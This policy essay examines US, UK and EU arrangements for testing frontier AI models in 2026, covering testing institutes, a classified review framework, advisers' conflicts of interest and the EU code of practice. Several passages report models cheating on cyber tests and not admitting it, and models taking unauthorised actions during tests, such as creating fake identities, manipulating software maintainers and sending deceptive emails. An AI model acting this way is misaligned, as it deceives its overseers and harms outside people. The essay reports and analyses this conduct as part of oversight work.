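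CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024, and both later renegotiated their terms to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By the time Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, Fortune (2026) reported.

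Under the May agreements, developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and specialists from across the government can take part through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). A model that refuses nearly every hacking request will look harmless in a test, however good it is at hacking. Testers therefore need a version without safeguards to measure the model's ability, and a version with them to measure how hard it is to get past the refusals. A centre with both is well placed to settle disputes like the one over Fable 5, in which officials talked about the model's ability and Anthropic about how hard it was to get past the refusals. However, developers can decline to supply the version without safeguards.

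AISI cannot demand a model either, but it seems to get more out of its access. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is decent evidence that the British testers find more, as one would expect from their budget. It is not conclusive, because developers choose what these documents include, and CAISI may have shared its findings privately.

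### What the institutes test and publish

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it runs two kinds of hacking test. Narrow tasks check single skills at four levels of difficulty. Cyber ranges are simulated networks with built-in weak points, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. AISI also tests safeguards, as it did when it jailbroke Fable 5. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) describes AISI's July report on honesty, which found that all five frontier models it checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

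CAISI publishes less than it used to. In the week that Anthropic released Fable, news came out that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order. Testing inside the government was to continue. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing Wall Street Journal reporting, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials.

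The centre still published some research early in the pause. In July it released a 21-page CAISI *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and, with AISI, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both models are Chinese, and their developers had released the weights or were about to, so anyone with enough computing power could run them. The public has less need of a government report on such a model than on an American one whose internal workings only its developer can examine. ABC News reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research.

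Even the reports on Chinese models had become narrower. In an August letter to Lutnick, Representative Ro Khanna complained that the centre no longer reported how much these models repeat Chinese state propaganda (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The administration's own AI Action Plan had directed the centre to study this and, as appropriate, publish the results.

Both institutes publish findings about capabilities and safeguards, without estimating the probability of any harm. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The two institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

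Comparisons of this kind give officials part of what they need to judge an export control like the June order. If a free Chinese model has the hacking skill that the best closed models had four months earlier, then keeping an American model of that level away from criminals protects against that skill for roughly four months. However, one pair of models is weak evidence for the length of the gap, and the figure does not measure how many attacks would have happened in those months.

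Testing alone cannot easily supply even the success rate, at least when the rate is low. Suppose a model fails a simulated attack in all of *k* independent attempts. The highest success rate *s* that fits this record at the usual 95% confidence level is given by

(1 − *s*)ᵏ = 0.05

After 20 failures in a row, *s* could still be as high as 14%. A tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to show that *s* is below one in 1,000, the rate in the earlier hospital example. The finding that "the model could not complete the attack" is therefore weaker than it sounds if criminals can try thousands of times.

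Turning such results into a risk estimate also requires knowledge of attackers, and Britain has an advantage in getting it. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and AISI's interim director, who took the post in September 2025, was formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ. AISI therefore has close access to people who could supply this knowledge, though the published work does not yet include it.

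### The 2026 executive order and the confidential review

In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) has the people who know most about attackers, and an executive order of 2 June 2026 gave them much of the job of judging AI risk. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to build two things within 60 days.

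The first is a classified set of tests for hacking ability, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models exceed it. The second is a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI, has only a consulting role. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials thought the order was giving a new group the work that CAISSI already did.

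The threshold still measures capability. The order does not require the agencies to estimate how likely or how damaging an attack would be, although the NSA could probably do so better than any developer. The order is also limited to hacking, so it would not cover a model just because it was unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

CISA, one of the agencies sharing the work, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under the current administration, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

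The White House went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August. It does not plan to publish the framework, three people told Axios (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), so its contents are known only through leaks. The framework reportedly applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it does not clearly define either condition (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, 2026). Developers are supposed to hand over a version of the model close to launch. A mix of administration officials then reviews it, with no single agency in charge. Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most.

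Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google read a draft of the rules and sent joint comments. Among other things, they asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference. Consulting the companies was sensible, since they know what is practical, but outsiders could not read or answer their comments, as they could have in a public consultation.

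The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found (60 pages), including a seven-page framework dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense for two reasons. Detailed benchmarks for offensive hacking could help criminals improve their own systems, as Campus Technology pointed out, and developers could train a model to do badly on tasks they had seen. Neither reason applies to the definition of a covered model, the list of trusted partners or the deadline for a decision. Nolan quoted a post on X by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants stronger federal rules, which complained that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

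People disagree about how voluntary the process is. The order rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. But ten days after the president signed it, the government forced Fable 5 offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote was done "at the request of the US government". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, argues from these events that no developer can now safely refuse. The Center is an advocacy group and a harsh critic of the president, but the inference is hard to avoid. Such pressure may get the government better access than the old agreements did, but it gives developers none of the protections of a real licensing law, such as published criteria and a right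 of appeal.

### What the removal of Collin Burns cost

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the testing centre, but he lasted four days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published in the Daily Signal, cites sources who said Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department decided on someone else. Both accounts could be true, because the second doesn't explain why the department changed its mind. At the time, the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over the Pentagon's use of its models.

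Burns had a possible conflict of interest. He would have been judging the work of recent colleagues, and if he still owned Anthropic shares, he would also have had money at stake. At Anthropic's May valuation, one millionth of the company was worth almost $1 million.

Exclusion is the bluntest remedy for this. Officials can instead sell their shares, which removes the financial interest but not friendships or habits of thought, or they can stay out of decisions about a former employer. Staying out would have been nearly useless for Burns, because in April the centre had announced testing agreements only with OpenAI and Anthropic. A director who stayed out of decisions about both companies would have had no announced agreement to oversee until the following month.

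The trade-off was sharper than usual because the experience that made Burns useful came from the two companies the centre most needed to judge. Someone who has recently worked at a developer knows which tests its staff trust and which results they would rather not discuss. An outsider would take a long time to learn this.

However, the administration did not bar everyone who had worked for an AI developer. Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning its models, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. The reported objection was to one company, with which the White House was in a dispute, so removing Burns did little to make the centre more independent of industry in general.

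It probably did not damage the tests much, either, because Christiano and other specialists stayed. It may hurt recruitment more, since a researcher who leaves a well-paid job at a developer for a small government office now has to consider that the post could disappear within a week.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV. Choosing Fall avoided the conflict that Burns would have had, but it did not make the centre more influential. After the June order, Fall held technical talks with Anthropic's staff and administration officials, while people closer to the president decided what would happen.

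He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*). Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department said at the time that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by early November.

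### Independence from developers and from politicians

Developers can pressure a tester by withholding models or offering jobs, and politicians can do so through appointments, budgets and permission to publish. An institute can be free of one kind of pressure and fully exposed to the other. Rules about shares and former employers address only pressure from developers.

CAISI's troubles in 2026 came mostly from the government. Officials removed one director, took down the web page about the new testing agreements without explanation and stopped the reports. OpenAI, by contrast, publicly asked the government to strengthen the centre. It may have done so because it prefers a technical office it knows to the NSA or to a regulator with real powers, but the request suggests that it was not trying to silence the centre.

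Developers can still benefit when politicians stop a tester from publishing. On 30 June, while the centre's reports were paused, Anthropic quoted the centre's praise of its safeguards, and readers had no report from the centre to compare with the quotation.

The White House has since taken a larger role in CAISI. In April, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage the agency. In October the administration was planning to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The next month, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

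Critics told the agency that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought the change could bring the centre more attention and money. The Fable episode somewhat supports the second view, because the White House had paid little attention to a centre several layers down in the Commerce Department. But one of the two men who would now supervise the centre's senior staff had helped to stop its reports. Private advice from a tester can be very useful to the president, but Congress and the public learn nothing from it unless someone releases the results.

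Some political control is legitimate because voters can remove a president but not a laboratory director. A White House that distrusts the head of an institute will also ignore its work. It would probably be better to protect the work itself with a law requiring a summary of each evaluation to be published by a set date, with secret details removed. Officials could still choose the director, but they could not hide an awkward result. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, has argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

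AISI is also close to politics. Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI. That closeness helps explain why the institute has more influence across government than CAISI, but it could become awkward if a prime minister were courting a company whose model had just done badly in a test.

### Whether AISI can afford to criticise

A tester that relies on developers' goodwill has a reason to be lenient. If AISI embarrasses a developer, the developer can withhold its next model until its public release. This risk can affect what the staff write even if nobody makes a threat.

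AISI has nevertheless published information that must have been unwelcome to developers. Its red-team lead disclosed progress on breaking Fable's safeguards on the day the model came out. The July finding on cheating was less unwelcome because all five models failed, so it did not put any company behind its rivals.

The clearest case came soon afterwards, when AISI announced that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests in July. AISI attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reported that the models had created fake identities on the software site GitHub, manipulated people who maintain real software and sent deceptive emails. AISI said the actions came from a few connected behaviours, not 19 separate incidents, so the counts are a poor measure of which model is more dangerous.

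The announcement was also embarrassing for AISI. Its staff had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, and they did not fully understand why the models had moved on to real targets. Since AISI published its own failures, it is probably not hiding many failures by others. The incident also shows that testing a dangerous model creates some risk, which a government has to weigh against the value of what it learns.

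Anthropic apparently did not retaliate for the June disclosure. The next month, AISI was testing Mythos 5 with the model's safeguards off, which would have been difficult without the company's help. Shutting out the best-known government testers would have raised questions about what Anthropic was hiding while it was trying to sell shares to the public. A company under less scrutiny might decide differently. Published criticism shows that AISI is sometimes willing to criticise, but not how often it has softened a finding or left one out. Outsiders could judge that if there were a public list of every model AISI tested, with any changes the developer asked for.

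The US government may be a bigger threat to AISI's access to models than any developer. The most important models are American, and when Axios asked in August whether foreign governments could be trusted partners under the confidential framework, the White House declined to comment and the British government did not reply. In October it was still unclear whether the framework bars developers from sharing models with other governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

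## Company leaders and outside experts advising the White House

The leaders of the largest US AI companies can also take their views directly to the president. On 29 September 2026, shortly after AI agents from several companies had gone rogue, Donald Trump met a group that included Elon Musk of SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI), Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Trump announced that the companies had signed a voluntary pact, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and called it "morally binding", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). He also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is why CAISSI has a second S.

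### The September accord

Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to monitor them, an external auditor and oversight by its board. The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that on 3 December the companies agreed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They also promised minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

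The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish and no penalty for breaking it. TechSpot noted that the companies also appear free to choose their own auditors and keep the findings private. Microsoft and Amazon, which both train large models, did not sign.

An audit of this kind would also cover only part of what officials have to judge. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring catches 95% of a model's attempts to break into outside systems. If the model makes ten serious attempts a year, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A risk estimate therefore also requires the number of attempts and the damage a successful one would do, and the accord does not call for either. Its published terms are also mostly about models that misbehave, with little on people who misuse them.

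In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered. The accord may have somewhat more force than the word "voluntary" suggests, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers by breaking public promises, and a company that misleads investors about its compliance could face a lawsuit. But both remedies depend on someone discovering the deception, which is harder if the audits stay private.

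### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the meeting, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Defense Department and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, the members also include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser.

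The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. According to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, that period began on 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. The task force has no statutory authority, and its members did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

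All four leaders of the task force trained as lawyers. Kupor was managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, and Michael was an executive at Uber. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, may let the industry set up its own safety standards body, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. US stockbrokers have a body like this, but the Commission approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. The task force has no comparable power over AI companies.

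The Super Intelligence Force's most useful product for estimating risk may be a system that Michael is building for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A complete record of such incidents would provide the base rates missing from most arguments about AI risk. However, a developer that watches its models closely will find more incidents and could look more dangerous than a careless one. The force warned companies that it would not tolerate late reports, but this does not address incidents that companies fail to notice.

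### The science council's report on AI risk

At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Gold, the report is to cover threats to computer systems and essential services, biosecurity, technology with both civilian and military uses, and how to control models and hold someone accountable for them. The council had not published it by early December.

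The 13 members whom the White House named in March 2026 have these main business interests:

| Interest | Members |
|---|---|
| Frontier models | Sergey Brin (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) |
| Chips, servers or cloud computing for AI | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle) |
| Investment in AI companies | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz) |
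| Nuclear or fusion power, partly for data centres | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
| Mostly other fields | Fred Ehrsam (cryptocurrency), David Friedberg (crop genetics), John Martinis (quantum computing) |

Eight of the 13 council members would gain or lose directly from a change in spending on AI. The council also overlaps with the signatories of the accord, which include Google, Meta and Nvidia, and it will now advise on how to hold such companies accountable. Sacks co-chairs the council and belongs to the force that commissioned its report.

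None of the members is mainly known for work on risk analysis. DeWitte has the closest training, a doctorate in nuclear engineering, where engineers have calculated the probability of accidents for decades. Friedberg founded a company that sold weather insurance to farmers and had to price the risk of bad harvests. Several members know a great deal about running large computer systems, but none specializes in infectious disease, though the report covers biosecurity.

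Members do not have to write the report themselves. Earlier councils set up working groups with outside specialists. A good group could make up for most of these gaps, but it would not remove the conflicts of interest, because members would still decide which conclusions to adopt.

### The rules on advisers' conflicts

US law has several rules for people who advise the government while keeping outside interests.

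| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Advisory Committee Act (1972) | a charter, balanced membership, public notice of meetings, mostly open sessions and public records | groups made up only of permanent officials, subcommittees that report to a parent committee, and sessions on classified matters |
| Criminal conflict-of-interest statute (18 U.S.C. § 208) | federal employees must stay out of particular matters that directly affect their own finances or those of close family or a current employer | broad policy questions, former employers, friendships and beliefs |
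| Special government employee status | an adviser may serve for up to 130 days a year, and § 208 applies | the adviser can keep an outside job and salary, and usually files a confidential financial disclosure |
| Waivers under § 208 | the appointing official must decide in writing that the interest is too small to matter or, for advisory committees, that the need for the adviser outweighs it | the official who wants the adviser makes the decision, and the public may have to ask for a copy |

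The statute's reach depends mostly on what counts as a particular matter. If Huang served on the council as a special government employee, he could probably help write a chapter on how AI might endanger the electricity grid, because that is a broad policy question. A proposal to license the handful of companies that train frontier models would probably count as a particular matter because it targets a small, identifiable group, and it could reduce Nvidia's sales. A regulation excuses advisory committee members from some conflicts that come from their jobs, but not from owning shares in their employer, so Huang would probably have to stay out of the licensing discussion or get a waiver.

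Committees can also appoint a person to represent an industry. Representatives are not government employees, so § 208 does not apply to them. The arrangement is defensible if everyone knows that the person speaks for an interest group, but poor for a committee whose report people will read as neutral science.

Sacks advised Trump in 2025 under waivers, one of which covered his AI interests. The New York Times later counted at least 449 companies with ties to AI among his investments. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest. Waivers at least give critics a document to examine, while an adviser who decides alone that a question is too broad for the statute may leave no record.

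The Super Intelligence Force can consult companies much less openly than the council can. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court held that outsiders do not turn a group of officials into an advisory committee unless they have a vote or a veto. Company leaders can therefore meet the force in private and influence its report without triggering the Act. Sacks's membership might complicate this if he is not a permanent official. But Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence, and the Act lets him exempt, on national security grounds, committees that his office sets up or uses.

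### Advisers and recruits under Biden

The Biden administration also sought advice about the AI industry from its leaders. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board. More than half of the members ran companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Huang of Nvidia and Su of AMD were both members, and both are now on Trump's council.

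The board was better balanced than the current council because it also included civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials. Its main product, published in November 2024, was a voluntary framework that divided responsibility for safe AI among cloud companies, developers, infrastructure operators and others. The framework sorted risks into types but didn't estimate how likely they were. The Trump administration ended the memberships of the department's advisory committees in January 2025, so the board never produced a second framework.

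Critics have paid more attention to Biden's White House staff. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy, using a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks.

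CSET got almost all its money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main funder, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan went on to help design limits on advanced chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz wrote that such arrangements raised reasonable concerns that fellows were shaping policy "to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

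Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Some of the evidence supports him. Georgetown paid his salary, but the federal government reimbursed it, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his work in government. And the foundation began funding CSET about two years before Anthropic existed, which makes it unlikely that the early grants were meant to help the company.

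Sincere bias among advisers is a more plausible worry than a scheme to enrich Anthropic. An administration that recruits from one centre with one main donor is likely to hear a narrow range of views about which AI risks matter. The conflict-of-interest statute does little to prevent this, because it covers the financial interests of an adviser's employer but not those of the employer's donors. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

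Matheny also brought useful experience from running IARPA, an intelligence research agency that funded large tournaments to measure forecasters' accuracy. Few White House advisers on AI, in either administration, have known as much about how to turn expert opinion into probabilities and test them.

Staff can have more direct links to companies under Trump's Tech Force, whose recruits may keep shares in their old companies. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that nearly 30 AI companies can place about 1,000 employees in federal departments, and that most of these companies have donated to Trump directly or indirectly. The June executive order directed the personnel office to hire more security specialists through the programme.

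Officials also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, both joined Anthropic. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, on its board, and Meta made Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, its president. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), written for a watchdog group, argues that companies use such hires to get lax regulation and lucrative contracts.

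The hires alone do not show that anyone softened a judgement while in office, and former officials can teach a company what evidence a government needs. But the law mainly restricts former officials' contact with the government on a company's behalf. It lets them advise the company privately on how to persuade their old colleagues.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the government. In December 2026, officials had to explain the danger.

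On 2 December the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director's office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The three bodies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). But in a separate notice that day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" (quoted in The Rupture Brief, 2026). The NSA told the owners of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is meant to withstand future quantum computers.

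Eight technology companies, including both developers, supported the faster move the same day. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that on 3 December, members of the Super Intelligence Force and the companies that had signed the accord jointly repeated the assessment that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In a joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two developers judged that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They had consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, so their statement is not an independent check on the government's assessment.

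None of these statements is a risk estimate. They do not name the affected algorithms, say how long an attack would take to develop or give a probability. The two NSA descriptions can still both be true, as a rule of thumb from the mathematician Michele Mosca shows. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years until its owner has switched to safe cryptography, and *z* the number of years until an attacker can break the old kind. The data are at risk if

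*x* + *y* > *z*

because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose, with invented figures, that *z* is six years and the switch takes two. Payment details that matter for three years are safe, since 3 + 2 is less than 6. A diplomatic message that must stay secret for 25 years is not. "No immediate threat" therefore says little about long-lived secrets, and an official would most want to know *z*, which nobody has published.

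The developers' actions are more informative than the words they use to describe the risk. Both had planned to switch their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to do it in the first half of 2027. Moving the date forward is expensive, so they probably think a practical attack within a few years is a real possibility. They may also have done it because the government asked them to, or because they want to look responsible.

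OpenAI and Anthropic had reasons to sound calm. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as preparing to go public while trying to reassure investors and governments. Alarm could also bring restrictions on their research. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA had already halted the companies' cryptography research and proposed rules for future work. But finding flaws that human experts had missed is excellent publicity for a model.

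The government was better able to check this claim than it had been with Fable 5, because the NSA employs many of the country's best cryptographers. It is not public whether they reproduced the results. But the agency has its own conflict of interest. It protects American communications and also breaks into foreign ones, so it can benefit when a weakness stays secret.

Outside experts could do very little to check the government's encryption warnings because they did not have the findings behind them. Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but this is only weak reassurance.

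In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two attacks in detail (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). One greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other attacked a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so publishing them carried little risk. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. The improved attack on AES was harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help in such cases, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem means what its author thinks.

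The developers had a much better reason for secrecy in December, because working methods could help attackers before anyone had replaced the old cryptography. Soghoian argues that the government should brief outside cryptographers and let them talk, and that the standards institute NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA. A small group could read the findings in confidence and publish only a range for *z* and the reasons for any disagreement. Even a range might hint at where attackers should look, but the NSA has already published guidance on which encryption methods operators should remove.

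## The EU code of practice and its rules on estimating risk

Unlike the American arrangements described so far, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that train the most capable models to estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harm could be, and to report their estimates to a regulator. But the companies may choose their own methods and give the estimates in words instead of numbers.

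The code adds practical detail to the AI Act, an EU law. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 55 requires companies to test general-purpose models "with systemic risk", assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but it does not specify how to assess that risk.

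Companies can sign the code or show another way that they meet the same duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

### How experts and companies drafted the code

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its three chairs were Matthias Samwald, who studies AI in medicine; Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

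Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The experts published a first draft in November and received 354 written submissions on it. They had published two more drafts by March 2025. The final text was due in early May but came out on 10 July.

Model developers also had their own workshops in each of the four drafting rounds, where they could discuss the text directly with the chairs. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explained that the code was mainly addressed to these companies and said that everyone else would receive high-level minutes.

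Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process through interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, found 15 US companies on the reported invitation list for the workshops, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. They had separate online meetings, where participants could not unmute themselves and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the code, normally considered only the ten questions with the most votes. Sources told the groups that participants never received the promised minutes. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, when there was little left to change. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that a few leading US companies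 had exclusive access to the latest version of the text.

A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. But the Commission itself announced separate workshops for developers, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. A better defence is that the chairs needed to hear from the companies that would have to carry out the rules. If the sources are right that the minutes were withheld, this defence does not excuse it, because minutes would have let outsiders respond to what the companies said.

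The best evidence that lobbying changed the text concerns discrimination. Google and Microsoft argued in identical wording that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one, and the chairs moved it in the third draft. They may still have done so on the merits, because the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities, and much weaker models can discriminate too.

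Lobbying on the rules for assessing risk seems to have been lighter. A source at a non-profit told the campaign groups that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but far less than they had resisted the rules on copyright.

The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Microsoft had named one of them, Wavestone, a partner of the year. Another, Intellera, belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. The third, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. The Commission's tender had ruled out conflicting interests that could harm the work, and the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, according to Kroet (2025) in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*.

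Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summaries can influence a text because busy chairs may read little else, but the investigation did not find that anyone had slanted the summaries. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaign groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

Industry had a much smaller part in a survey conducted during the drafting period, which asked experts about risk measures. About 41% of respondents came from academia, 40% from non-profits and 8% from industry. At least 91% thought each measure was technically feasible. They rated incident reporting and sharing security information as the most effective, with 70% to 91% agreeing, depending on the type of risk.

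The final code requires incident reports within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The respondents agreed that reporting works, but they were judging measures rather than estimating risks. An official cannot learn from their agreement how much reporting would reduce the chance of an attack, and nobody can later check that agreement against what happened.

### From a list of risks to a decision

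Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code has to go through five steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** The company lists systemic risks that its model could pose, using past incidents and information about similar models. Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen.
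2. **Model them.** It works out the pathways from the model to the harm. For a cyberattack on a hospital, a pathway might run from finding a software flaw to breaking in, spreading through the network and shutting down the computers.
3. **Estimate them.** It estimates the probability and severity of the harm.
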